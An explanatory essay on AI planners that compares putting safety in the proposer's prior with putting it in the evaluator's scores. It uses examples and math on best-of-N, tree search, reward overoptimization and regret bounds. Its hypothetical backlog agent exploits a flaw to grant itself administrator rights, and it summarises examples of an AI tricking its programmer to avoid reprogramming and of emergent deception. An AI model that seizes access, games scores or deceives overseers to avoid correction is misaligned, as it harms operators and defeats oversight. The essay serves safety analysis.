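# Where to put safety in a planning system: in the plans it proposes or in how it scores them

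## What do the proposer and the evaluator each do in a planning system?

A planner is a program that compares possible courses of action before committing to one. Many AI planners split this work between a proposer, which generates candidate plans, and an evaluator, which scores each one. The proposer is usually a neural network that defines a probability distribution over plans, so it generates some plans often and others almost never. A search procedure collects the candidates, compares their scores and chooses which one to carry out. A plan might be a chess move, a second of motion for a robot arm, or several hours of work by a software agent.

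A planning system selects a dangerous plan only if the proposer generates it and the evaluator scores it above the other candidates. Designers can try to stop such a plan at either point, and researchers disagree about which one designers can rely on.

### The loop in three kinds of planner

In the simplest version, best-of-N, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt, a second model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, distinguish this score from the true reward it is meant to track. The score comes from an imperfect reward model, a network that predicts how good an answer is. The true reward depends on, for example, whether a piece of code works or whether people prefer the answer, and the designer doesn't know it when the system chooses. "True value" is the general term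 for how good a plan is by the standard the designers care about. N is the search budget, or how much proposing and scoring the planner can do before it acts.

The candidates are now often complete agent runs. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole record of an agent's work on a task, including its code edits and calls to outside tools, as one candidate. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line computing tasks, a perfect selector with access to every run on the public leaderboard would solve 98.9% of the tasks. The paper's scorer, which is another language model, reaches 86.5%. The comparison is loose because the higher figure pools runs from many different systems, but it suggests that much of the remaining difficulty is in picking the right run. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap, finding that sampling more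 runs raises the chance that one of them is right, but that the agents often fail to choose it.

Tree search builds a plan step by step. The best-known example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) outlines. A policy network gives each available move a probability. The search then runs a fixed number of simulations, each of which follows a line of moves and scores the position it reaches. Moves get more simulations if they have a high probability, have a high estimated value, or have rarely been tried, and the program plays according to how often it visited each move. The policy network, which is the proposer, therefore also affects which moves the search spends its simulations on, though its influence shrinks as the simulations add up.

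Robot controllers run the loop many times within one task. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) study Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI). They first train a policy to imitate recorded behaviour. At each control step, the planner adds random noise to the sequence of actions this policy would produce, making 256 variants, each 20 steps long. It scores all the variants and averages them, weighting each in proportion to exp(score/λ). The robot executes only the first action of that average, and then the planner repeats the procedure from the new position.

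The constant λ is the temperature. At a high temperature, all 256 variants count about equally. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on the highest-scoring variant, and MPPI becomes best-of-N as λ approaches zero. Search strength therefore depends on how strongly the planner favors high-scoring plans as well as on how many plans it draws. Bakshi and Bose ran the same planner with a learned scorer and with the true reward. In the main experiments they let it plan on the exact simulator, so a loss that appears only with the learned scorer can be traced to the scorer rather than to errors in the predicted physics.

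### Priors, value functions and verifiers

The proposer prior is the probability that the proposer assigns to a plan before any scoring. The name is a little misleading because, as Grill and colleagues note, it follows the usage of the AlphaZero papers and has nothing to do with Bayesian statistics. The prior measures how readily the proposer generates a plan, which may have little to do with how good the plan is.

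An evaluator is anything that scores plans, including a human judge. One common kind is the value function, which predicts the total future reward from a given state or action. A planner needs something like it whenever its search ends before all the consequences of a plan have played out. For example, a chess program that looks ten moves ahead still has to score the position it reaches.

A verifier, in the narrow sense, accepts or rejects a plan against a stated requirement. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, which searches for mathematical proofs in a formal language and uses a proof checker to accept or reject the result. Many papers use the word more loosely. Kwok and colleagues' "verifier" produces a continuous score, and *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) defines a "score-based verifier" as anything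 that maps an answer or a recorded run to a number.

A ranking always produces a winner, even when every plan in a batch is bad, whereas an accept-or-reject test can reject them all. The winner may also score only slightly higher than the other plans. When *Agent-as-a-Verifier* applied the scoring method of Kwok and colleagues to 180 runs from tasks with both successful and failed runs, 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55.

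### An agent with a backlog

Suppose a company asks a software agent to clear a backlog of crashed overnight data transfers. The agent can (A) repair the scripts, (B) ask an administrator for wider permissions so that it can rerun the transfers itself, or (C) exploit a flaw in the set-up to grant itself administrator rights. The evaluator scores each plan by estimating what percentage of the transfers will have finished by morning. It gives A 60, B 70 and C 95.

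C comes last by the company's own standard, because an agent with administrator rights can read the payroll and switch off the logs, and nobody agreed to that. 95 is a good estimate of how many jobs would finish, but finished jobs are only part of what the company cares about.

C is a small case of acquiring power as a means to something else. The task doesn't mention power, but extra access helps with it, as it would with almost any task. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The technical alignment problem*, explains that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gaining influence or avoiding shutdown, if the system has preferences about the future and can plan flexibly. This pattern is known as instrumental convergence. In his example, an AI built to cure cancer sees its programmer open a laptop. The proposer suggests accepting reprogramming, and the evaluator rejects that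 plan because it would make a cure less likely. The proposer then suggests tricking the programmer, and the evaluator accepts.

### Measuring how far search moves the planner

Search changes how often each plan gets carried out. For example, a proposer might give plan A a prior probability of 80%, plan B 19% and plan C 1%. If two planners select differently among these proposals, one could drift towards B and the other towards C.

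| | Proposer prior | Planner drifting to B | Planner drifting to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repair the scripts | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| B, ask for permissions | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| C, take administrator rights | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0 | 1.04 | 3.28 |

Both divergences use the ratio of each plan's new probability to its prior probability. KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios, weighted by the new probabilities. For the planner drifting to C, it is 0.62 × ln(0.775) + 0.19 × ln(1) + 0.19 × ln(19), or about 0.40. Chi-squared divergence is the average of the squared differences between each ratio and 1, weighted by the prior probabilities. For the same planner, it is 0.80 × (0.775 − 1)² + 0.19 × (1 − 1)² + 0.01 × (19 − 1)², or about 3.28.

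By KL the two planners have moved equally far. By chi-squared the one drifting to C has moved three times as far, and 3.24 of its 3.28 comes from C alone, whose probability grew nineteenfold. The contrast gets starker for rarer plans. A planner that always executes C has a KL divergence of 4.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 99. If C's prior were one in ten thousand, the figures would be 9.2 and 9,999. (Huang and colleagues put a factor of one half in front of the chi-squared formula. Bakshi and Bose leave it out, and so do these figures.)

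Designers use such measures to limit how far the planner can move from the original model. In the standard form, which *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) sets out, the planner maximises the score minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence.

Keeping a planner close to its proposer does no harm if the proposer already gives good plans high probability. Huang and colleagues call this property coverage. They measure it by dividing a plan's probability under a good policy by its proposer prior, then averaging over the plans the good policy chooses, so lower is better. A good policy that always repairs the scripts gets 1/0.80, or 1.25, which is excellent. If the only good plan had C's prior of 1%, the figure would be 100, and a planner held close to its proposer would rarely find that plan.

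### Three ways to block plan C

The company could make C improbable by training the proposer to avoid such actions, but Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* that refusal training tends to leave unsafe behaviour unlikely but still reachable. With a prior of 1%, C turns up in about 10% of batches of ten plans and in 63% of batches of a hundred, and best-of-N executes it every time because it has the top score. If the agent has no command that can alter access rights, directly or indirectly, C's prior is exactly zero and no number of draws will produce it.

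Lin and colleagues measure this kind of protection by searching through an agent's possible runs, excluding those below a chosen probability, and calculating how much of the probability falls on safe ones. Testers who look at a single typical run miss the rest. The measurement describes only the agent's own sampling, so adding a selector that favours unsafe runs would make a safe outcome less likely.

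The company could instead change the score. If the evaluator subtracts 200 points for unauthorised access, C drops from 95 to −105 and loses to A however often the proposer produces it. But the evaluator may not detect the same act in another form, such as an edit to a configuration file that widens the agent's access as a side effect. A plan it misses keeps its high score, and a longer search is more likely to find such a plan. Researchers call it overoptimization when searching harder keeps raising the score while the true value falls.

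A verifier could instead reject every plan in which the agent changes its own access rights, whatever the plan's score. B passes because an administrator makes the change. If a batch contains only versions of C, the agent has to draw again or stop and report that it has no acceptable plan. The rule protects the company only against ways of gaining access that are covered by both the rule's wording and the program that checks it.

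### The two positions

On one view, safety ultimately depends on the evaluator, because a strong search will find C or something equivalent, and only a low score can then stop the system from executing it. Byrnes frames the problem as getting the reward function to match the designer's intentions and the learned value function to match the reward, so that the system carries out a plan only if it fits those intentions. Nate Soares (2023), in *Deep Deceptiveness*, adds a reason to distrust trained habits in the proposer. If deceiving its operators serves an AI's objective, the AI can recombine general problem-solving skills into a route to deception that its training never covered. A habit of avoiding C would have the same weakness as long as administrator rights help clear the backlog.

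The opposing view is based on planners that people can build. These have finite search budgets, so the prior still affects which plans they find. Their evaluators also make errors, and search tends to find those errors. According to Huang and colleagues, the danger lies in the tail of the proposer's distribution, because the reward model is more error-prone on these rare plans and a larger N makes them more likely to appear. Keeping the planner near plans that the proposer readily produces makes its scores more reliable. Designers can do this with a small N, a divergence penalty, or a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of plans.

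Both sides can accept that a flawless evaluator would make limits on the proposer unnecessary for safety. They disagree about how strong search will become relative to the prior and how wrong the evaluator will be about the plans that search finds.

### What it means to locate safety in a component

Engineers of safety-critical systems justify trusting a system with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines in the usual way as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that the system is safe for a given use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the idea to AI systems within a particular training or deployment context. Locating safety in a component means making the safety case rely on that component being correct. The argument would then fail if that component failed, though other components may still do useful work.

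For the backlog agent, a safety case that relies on the prior needs evidence that C and its equivalents are rare enough at the search budget the company will use. If someone later raises N from ten to a thousand, that evidence no longer applies, even though the proposer hasn't changed. A safety case that relies on the evaluator needs evidence about the scores of every plan the search might reach, including the strange ones. With a verifier, the evidence must show that the rule captures what the company means by unauthorised access and that the checker applies it correctly.

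A case can also rest on two components, so that C gets through only if both fail. The reviewer then has to check whether a single oversight could make both fail. For example, both would fail on a new command that changes access rights if neither the training data nor the rule mentions it.

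## Does strong enough search make the proposer irrelevant?

Suppose the backlog agent's developers train it until it proposes taking administrator rights once in a million plans instead of once in a hundred. How much safer this makes the agent depends on how hard the planner searches. Some researchers think that if the planner is capable enough, the training makes the agent almost no safer.

### The case for relying on the score alone

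Their argument has three premises:

1. A strong enough search finds any plan that scores highly.
2. If the proposer gives such a plan a low prior, the search takes longer to find it but still finds it.
3. Plans that seize resources or evade oversight score highly on most objectives, unless the score counts against them.

If all three hold, training a proposer to avoid such plans only delays them, because a search for plans that work will find them again.

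The third premise has some mathematical support. An earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues shows that in fully observable environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that stays alive and keeps its options open. Real environments are only partly observable and real agents aren't optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022) studied a much wider range of decision-makers, including random ones. They found that a tendency to seek power requires only retargetability, which roughly means that changing the objective changes what the system ends up doing. A planner isn't retargetable if its prior determines its choice regardless of the scores, so the result applies only to the extent that search can override the prior.

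The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* presents a thought experiment about a proposer with no goals. A user asks a text predictor for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model outputs a short script that would prompt the model for ideas, prompt it again for code to implement each idea, and run all of that code. The model produces this script because it is a good answer to a request for better answers. The user reads the script and doesn't run it, but in the essay, it could grow into a self-improving swarm of programs. The example explains why a proposer without bad motives might not be enough to make a planning system safe.

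Two well-known designs put safety in the score. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposes that engineers find the search process inside a trained AI and point it at a target they choose, such as the user's intention. This would need far better tools for reading a network's internals. The proposal doesn't limit which plans the search may consider, so safety depends entirely on getting the target right. Wentworth concedes that aiming a superintelligence at a slightly wrong target would be fatal.

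In the lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, Yann LeCun (2024), then at Meta, describes a planner that searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. One cost measures distance from the goal. The others are "guardrail" costs, which the system can't alter and which apply to every predicted step of the plan. LeCun, who isn't worried about machines seizing power, wants safety "by design, not by fine-tuning" because he thinks fine-tuning can't control what a language model generates. In his model, each word or word fragment has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, so an answer of length n stays correct with probability (1−e)^n. If e is 1%, only 37% of answers of length 100 are correct. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nothing repairs them, but an agent that tests and corrects its own work breaks both assumptions.

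The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected, in the discussion under Wentworth's proposal, that a system limited to 10^15 arithmetic operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or perhaps a million, so the outcome would depend mainly on which plans it came up with. On this view, the premise about low priors depends on whether the delay a low prior causes is longer than anyone will search.

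### Drawing whole plans at random

In best-of-N, a plan with prior probability p has a 1−(1−p)^N chance of appearing at least once in N draws, so a small p delays its appearance. When p is one in a million, the chance is about 0.1% at N = 1,000, 63% at N = 1,000,000, and 99% at about N = 4.6 million. If p is exactly zero, the chance is zero at any N.

So a planner has to draw roughly 1/p plans before the one in question is likely to appear. Best-of-N also can't multiply the probability of any plan by more than N. Even if the evaluator always gives C the top score, a planner that draws 1,000 plans per task will execute a one-in-a-million C at most once in a thousand tasks on average. Unlike most safety arguments for planners, this guarantee needs no assumption about the evaluator.

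But p and N are easy to get wrong. p should be the total probability of all plans with the same effect. If there are a thousand ways to gain administrator rights and each has a prior of one in a million, then p is 0.1%, and a thousand draws have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. N should count the draws from every run of the planner. A company that draws ten plans for each of 100,000 jobs has drawn a million plans. If p is one in a million, the chance that at least one of those plans was C is again 63%, even though each search drew only ten.

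The KL divergence of best-of-N also has an exact formula, log N − (N−1)/N, where the logarithm is natural. To derive it, label each plan with u, the fraction of the proposer's plans that score below it. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1), because the other N−1 draws all have to land below it. That density is also the ratio of the plan's new probability to its old one. KL is the average logarithm of the ratio, which is log N plus (N−1) times the average of log u. For the best of N draws, the average of log u is −1/N, and the formula follows. (It assumes that no two plans tie. With ties, it gives an upper bound.)

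The formula gives 1.4 for N = 10, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 12.8 for N = 1,000,000. It grows so slowly that it is a poor guide to the risk of drawing rare plans. When the number of draws rises from a thousand to a million, the divergence slightly more than doubles, but the chance of drawing a one-in-a-million plan rises more than 600-fold.

### How AlphaZero weighs the prior against the value

Tree search doesn't draw whole plans independently. At each position, AlphaZero's search picks the action a with the highest total of

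Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average value the search has found so far for action a, P(a) is the action's prior, n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the number of simulations at this position, and c is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus that is proportional to the prior and shrinks each time the search tries the action.

AlphaZero's designers wrote this rule by hand. Grill and colleagues later showed that the share of simulations each action receives approximates the distribution over actions that maximises expected value minus λ times a KL penalty for departing from the prior. Here λ is c√N/(|A|+N), where |A| is the number of available actions. For large N, λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a hundred times as many simulations cut the prior's influence to about a tenth. The exact solution gives each action the probability λP(a)/(α−Q(a)),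 with α set so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the backlog agent has two options and c is 1. The safe plan has a prior of 0.999 and a value of 0.5. Plan C has a prior of 0.001 and a value of 0.6. After 100 simulations, λ is 10/102, or about 0.098, and α is about 0.6023. C's share is 0.098 × 0.001 / 0.0023, or about 4%, roughly forty times its prior. After 10,000 simulations, C's share is 90%.

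| N | Weight on the prior (λ) | C's share in the exact solution | Chance that best-of-N draws C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.098 | 4% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 68% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 250,000 | 0.002 | 98% | practically 100% |

C starts to take over once λ falls below the 0.1 gap in value between the two plans. That happens after about (c/gap)² simulations, or 100 here. If C were better by only 0.01, about 10,000 simulations would be needed.

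The prior doesn't appear in that estimate, which is a weakness of the penalty. The usual KL penalty averages the log ratios over the planner's new distribution. Grill and colleagues' version reverses the divergence and averages over the prior, where C has a weight of only 0.001. Their penalty therefore comes almost entirely from moving probability away from the safe plan and hardly depends on C's prior. If the developers cut that prior to one in a million, C's share after 10,000 simulations is still 90%. With the same λ, the usual penalty would give C about 96% under the original prior but only 2% under the lower one. A designer who wants rare plans to stay rare should therefore check the direction of the divergence.

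### The wait for the first visit

Those figures assume that the search already has the right value for C, but in practice it gets an action's value only by trying it. In the plain statement of the algorithm in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026), untried actions start with a value of 0. C's total is then just its bonus, 0.001 × √N, while the safe plan's total stays slightly above 0.5. The search therefore doesn't try C until √N is about 500, which takes about 250,000 simulations. By then the exact solution would have given C a 98% share.

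Grill and colleagues prove a bound on how far the simulation shares can differ from the exact solution, but they assume in the proof that this solution is constant. Here the solution jumps when C gets its first score. They also note that the search needs a large budget to sample some actions even once.

Once the search has tried C, the planner is unlikely to stay with the safe plan. The search then picks C in every simulation for a long time, though C needs roughly another 250,000 simulations to overtake the safe plan's count. AlphaZero acts according to those counts, so it would be slow to switch to C. Grill and colleagues recommend acting on the exact solution instead, partly because a promising discovery then takes effect immediately. In their tests on video games and simulated control tasks, this improved performance, especially with few simulations. For the backlog agent, acting on the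 exact solution would roughly halve the time before C becomes the planner's main choice.

In this set-up the wait is about (0.5/P)² simulations, so it grows with the square of C's rarity. With a prior of one in a million, the first visit would take about 250 billion simulations, while best-of-N would probably draw the same plan within a few million samples. A search that keeps returning to whatever has worked so far can therefore take much longer than random sampling to try a plan the prior disfavors.

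This delay is unreliable because it depends on a programming convention, the starting value given to untried actions. If they start at 0.5, the value that the search has found so far, C is first tried after about 1,000 simulations. The delay also depends on the version of the rule. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes UCT-P, a variant that Grill and colleagues proposed, in which the bonus is c·√(P(a)·log N/(1+n(a))). The logarithm grows so slowly that C would wait for more than 10^108 simulations with a starting value of 0, but only about 1,000 with a starting value of 0.5. Researchers choose these settings to make programs play better, but the settings also determine whether the same soft prior acts almost like a ban or has almost no effect.

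Frankston and Howard's own algorithm avoids the long wait. It allocates simulations in proportion to the prior instead of adjusting as results come in, which lets it evaluate positions in large batches. On a single position, it often runs more than 40 times as fast as the standard search. C would be guaranteed a simulation if there were at least 1,000 to distribute. With fewer, C might get none, in which case the algorithm gives it a final probability of exactly zero. That zero depends on chance, though, and C could get a simulation in the next search.

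### Why adaptive search needs fewer samples

So far C has been a single rare action, but most plans have many steps. On those plans, a search that adapts as it goes does far better than blind sampling.

Suppose C takes six steps, and the proposer gives each one a probability of one in ten once the earlier steps are in place. The whole plan then has a prior of one in a million, so blind sampling needs about a million complete plans to find it. An adaptive search can draw several candidates for the first step, score them, keep the best and move on to the second. With 44 draws per step, it finds each step 99% of the time, so 264 draws find all six with a probability of about 94%. Adaptive search needs far fewer draws because it can find the steps one at a time instead of getting all six right in the same draw, so the draws needed for each step add rather than multiply.

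This works only if the evaluator scores half-finished plans well, and for the backlog agent it probably would. The agent might read the permission error that stopped a transfer, list the permissions it lacks, look up which accounts have them, find a script that runs under one of those accounts, check whether it accepts an edited file, and use it to restart the transfers. The first five steps are ordinary debugging, and each raises the estimate of how many transfers will finish by morning. Training the agent never to propose "take administrator rights" would do little to discourage any of these five steps.

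Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) argues that capable planners will mostly search in this piecemeal way. His example is planning a trip to the grocery store. There are many stores but few gaps in the calendar, so the shopper finds a free hour first and then picks a store near where they'll be. This rules out most possible trips without generating them. Generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones gets rapidly worse as a problem gains dimensions, and Wentworth thinks most of the work lies in breaking a large problem into small ones.

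A planner can also create its own shortcuts by temporarily ignoring a constraint. If it ignores the walls of a maze, it can use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide to which way to go, and it can do the same for any other destination. In his exchange with Shah, Wentworth suggests that convergent subgoals are shortcuts of this kind, because they depend much more on the environment than on the goal. I think this is the best argument for relying on the score alone.

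If he is right, a general planner will try the move "get more access" on almost any task, and C is much easier to reach than its prior as a complete plan suggests.

Another commenter on Wentworth's proposal doubted that shortcuts transfer easily. The chess engine Stockfish searches well because its shortcuts are specific to winning. If someone asked it to maximise the number of pawns it ever has, its rules for judging moves and its tables of solved endgames would stop helping. By the same reasoning, a proposer that has never practiced breaking into systems should be slow to find a way in, even if the score rewards it. Shah also expected trained systems to rely mainly on habits suited to their training tasks, although he accepted that redirecting the search could work on an AI that repeatedly calls the same search on subproblems. This offers little reassurance about the backlog agent, because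 finding C takes the same debugging skills as repairing the scripts.

Adaptive search can also fail badly when half-finished plans get misleading scores. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives an example, which *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) extends to AlphaZero's rule. The planner chooses up to 20 times in a row whether to stop or continue. Stopping at the first choice gives a reward of 0.95, stopping at the second gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing every time gives a reward of 1. The prior treats stopping and continuing as equally likely at each choice, so the best plan has a prior probability of one in 2^20, or about one in a million.

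A million blind draws would have a 61% chance of finding that plan. AlphaZero's rule keeps returning to the early exits, because every step towards the best plan makes the results look worse. With c at 2, Orseau and Munos's formula gives a lower bound of 2^256 simulations, or about 10^77, to find the best plan. (They print a larger number for this case, apparently because they used natural logarithms where the formula has base 2.) The bound doesn't cover programs that avoid revisiting finished paths. There are only 21 paths here, so a program that tried each one once would find the best plan.

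This is a counterexample to the premise that strong search finds any high-scoring plan, at least for any number of simulations a computer could run. Although UCT, the older search rule without a prior, converges on the best action as simulations increase without limit, it does even worse than AlphaZero's rule on this problem. But search misses a dangerous plan in this way only if the plan's early steps score badly, and C's early steps score well.

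### Which limits on the proposer survive

A proposer's soft preference among a few actions stops mattering as the search continues. The search soon tries every action, unless its settings keep it from trying the unlikely ones, and then chooses between them by value. The same happens if an agent is trained to choose B over C 999 times in 1,000 and the planner then runs thousands of simulations over the same short list.

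Small budgets preserve the prior's influence. If a robot controller draws 256 candidates and a possible motion has a prior of one in a million, that motion will turn up in about one batch in 4,000. That may be acceptable for a single decision. But a controller that plans ten times a second would draw 4,000 batches in under seven minutes, so the designers would need a far lower prior or a second safeguard.

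A plan of 50 steps, each with a probability of one in ten, has a prior of 10^-50, so blind sampling will never find it. But if the evaluator gives useful scores to partial plans, an adaptive search could find it with a few thousand draws. A long plan's rarity is therefore good evidence of safety only if the planner doesn't score partial plans, or if the plan's early steps look unpromising.

An option with a probability of exactly zero stays excluded however long the search runs, but it is hard to train a network to produce that zero. The usual output layer of a neural network gives every option some positive probability, so the zero generally has to come from outside the network, for example from a list of permitted commands. Search programs can also create zeros by pruning. As LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, programs for chess and Go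 explore only the moves that a network scores best. This pruning keeps the search manageable, but it removes a dangerous move only if the network ranks that move low.

Even a prior of exactly zero can fail to stop a tree search from trying an action. Under AlphaZero's rule, an untried action with a zero prior gets no bonus, so its total stays at its starting value of 0. In a game that scores a loss as −1 and a win as 1, that means a draw. Once every other action looks like a loss, the forbidden one has the highest total and the search tries it. To prevent this, the programmers have to delete the action from the list of options.

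Deleting actions works well for a chess program, which has a short list of legal moves, and for a robot arm whose motors can't exceed a certain force. It works much less well for an agent that can write and run its own code. If "run this program" stays on the list of commands, the agent can use it to do nearly everything the deletions were meant to prevent, as it did in the paperclip story. To get a real zero for C, the company would have to restrict what the agent's programs can do, for instance by running them under an account that can't gain administrator rights.

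The argument for relying on the score alone is therefore strongest for planners with open-ended tools, large search budgets and an evaluator that can score unfinished work. It is weak for planners that have a short, fixed list of actions or sample only a few complete plans. Developers can move a system from one group to the other unintentionally by raising N, scoring each step instead of sampling whole runs, or training the proposer on the plans that search selected, which would make C more likely in the next search. Penalising C in the score would still work after any of these changes, as long as the evaluator detects C in whatever form the search finds it.

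## What does search do to an evaluator that is slightly wrong?

Every learned evaluator makes some mistakes. Its error may average only one point in a hundred across all the plans the proposer generates, but the planner executes only the plan with the highest score, and that score is more likely than most to be wrong.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose the backlog agent proposes only harmless repair plans. Their true values follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. The evaluator adds an independent error, also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The highest-scoring of ten plans scores 70.9 on average, but its true value averages only about 65.4. With a thousand plans, the average top score rises to 82.9 and the average true value of that plan to 71.5.

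A plan can win because it is good or because its error is large and positive, and most winners benefit from both. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that, for normal distributions, the winner's lead over the average plan divides between true value and error in proportion to their variances. The variances are equal here, so half of the lead is true value. If the errors had a standard deviation of 10, only a fifth of it would be.

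The true value keeps rising with N in this example, even though the scores overestimate it by more and more. Overestimation alone therefore doesn't produce overoptimization. The true value falls only if the errors have some further property, such as being larger on bad plans.

### The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured

In practice the true value often does fall. Gao and colleagues needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the small models and tracked the gold score. Some runs used best-of-N, and others used reinforcement learning, which changes the proposer itself.

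In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the small model's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gain in gold score follows d(α − βd) for best-of-N and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β depend on the reward model. With best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

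A KL penalty didn't improve this trade-off. At a given divergence, it raised the score reinforcement learning got from the small model, but not the gold score. The penalty just stopped the run earlier on the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

Larger reward models and more training data both gave higher gold scores. Changing the proposer's size made less difference to overoptimization, though the researchers tried only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger proposer started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

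The gold model is also a neural network, so the experiment measures only how far one reward model departs from another. Any difference between the gold model and what people want would be an additional error.

### How a small average error becomes a large loss

Gao and colleagues fitted curves to data, while Huang and colleagues prove how large the loss can get, given two numbers. The first is coverage, which is low when the proposer readily generates good plans. The second is the evaluator's error ε, the root mean squared difference between score and true reward over the proposer's own samples. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 means that scores are typically off by about 1% of that range.

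They measure the loss as regret, which is how far the planner's average true reward falls short of a good policy's. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the regret of best-of-N is at most

coverage/N + √(Nε²).

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to include a plan as good as the good policy's. The second term grows with N. Best-of-N can raise a plan's probability by at most a factor of N, so the mean squared error over the plans it selects is at most N times the mean squared error over the proposer's samples, or Nε². The average error is therefore at most √N ε.

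With ε at 0.01 and coverage of 16, the terms are:

| N | Missing the good plans (16/N) | Evaluator error (0.01 × √N) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.0016 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At N = 10,000 the bound covers the whole range of the reward, so it no longer guarantees anything, even though the evaluator is off by only a hundredth on typical plans.

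Whether the loss is that large depends on where the errors are. Suppose 1% of plans score just over 0.1 too high, enough to outrank plans that are 0.1 better, and every other score is exact. Then ε is 0.01. A batch of 100 has a 63% chance of including one of the overrated plans, so the planner loses about 0.06 on average. Another evaluator with the same ε might score one plan in 10,000 a full point too high and all the others exactly. Best-of-100 would rarely draw that plan, but best-of-10,000 would execute it 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that for any N some problem makes best-of-N lose roughly √(Nε²), so a better proof couldn't remove the term.

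They also show that even the best choice of N gives a regret proportional to ε^(2/3), or about 0.046 when ε is 0.01, whereas a better method could get a regret proportional to ε itself. Best-of-N falls short because raising N finds better plans but also allows rare plans with wrong scores to win.

### A limit for every selection rule

No method can avoid the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues prove that for any way of choosing among sampled plans, and any coverage of at least 16 that the proposer allows, there is a problem on which the regret is at least

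¼ × √(coverage × ε²).

With ε at 0.01, that is 0.01 for a coverage of 16 and 0.1 for a coverage of 1,600. More computation doesn't lower it.

This is because ε barely limits the evaluator's error on plans the proposer rarely generates. Suppose all the good plans together have a prior of 1/16. The evaluator can be wrong by 0.04 about each of them and still have an ε of 0.01, because 0.04² / 16 = 0.01². If the good plans have a prior of 1/1,600, it can be wrong by 0.4 with the same ε. The planner has only the scores and the prior probabilities, which don't show whether these plans are scored too high or too low.

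This limit depends on both the proposer and the evaluator. As ε approaches zero, so does the limit, which fits the view that a flawless evaluator makes the proposer irrelevant to safety. But at any fixed ε, the possible loss grows as good plans get rarer. Halving ε lowers the limit as much as making good plans four times as common. A company therefore needs a much more accurate evaluator if it wants its agent to find plans the proposer almost never generates than if it wants reliable routine work.

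The bound describes the worst case, and many real evaluators will do better. But regret is an average, so it can be low even when an agent occasionally does something disastrous. If a good repair counts as 1 and taking administrator rights counts as 0, an agent that takes administrator rights in one task in a hundred and is otherwise perfect has a regret of only 0.01.

### Capping the effect of a high score

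Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, comes within a constant factor of this limit. It maximises the expected score minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the proposer. The solution multiplies each plan's probability under the proposer by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if the score is below λ, where λ makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

To sample from this distribution, the planner draws N plans and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a batch of plans one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and executes the first one it accepts. A plan with a high score is more likely to be accepted, but the planner doesn't always execute the plan with the highest score.

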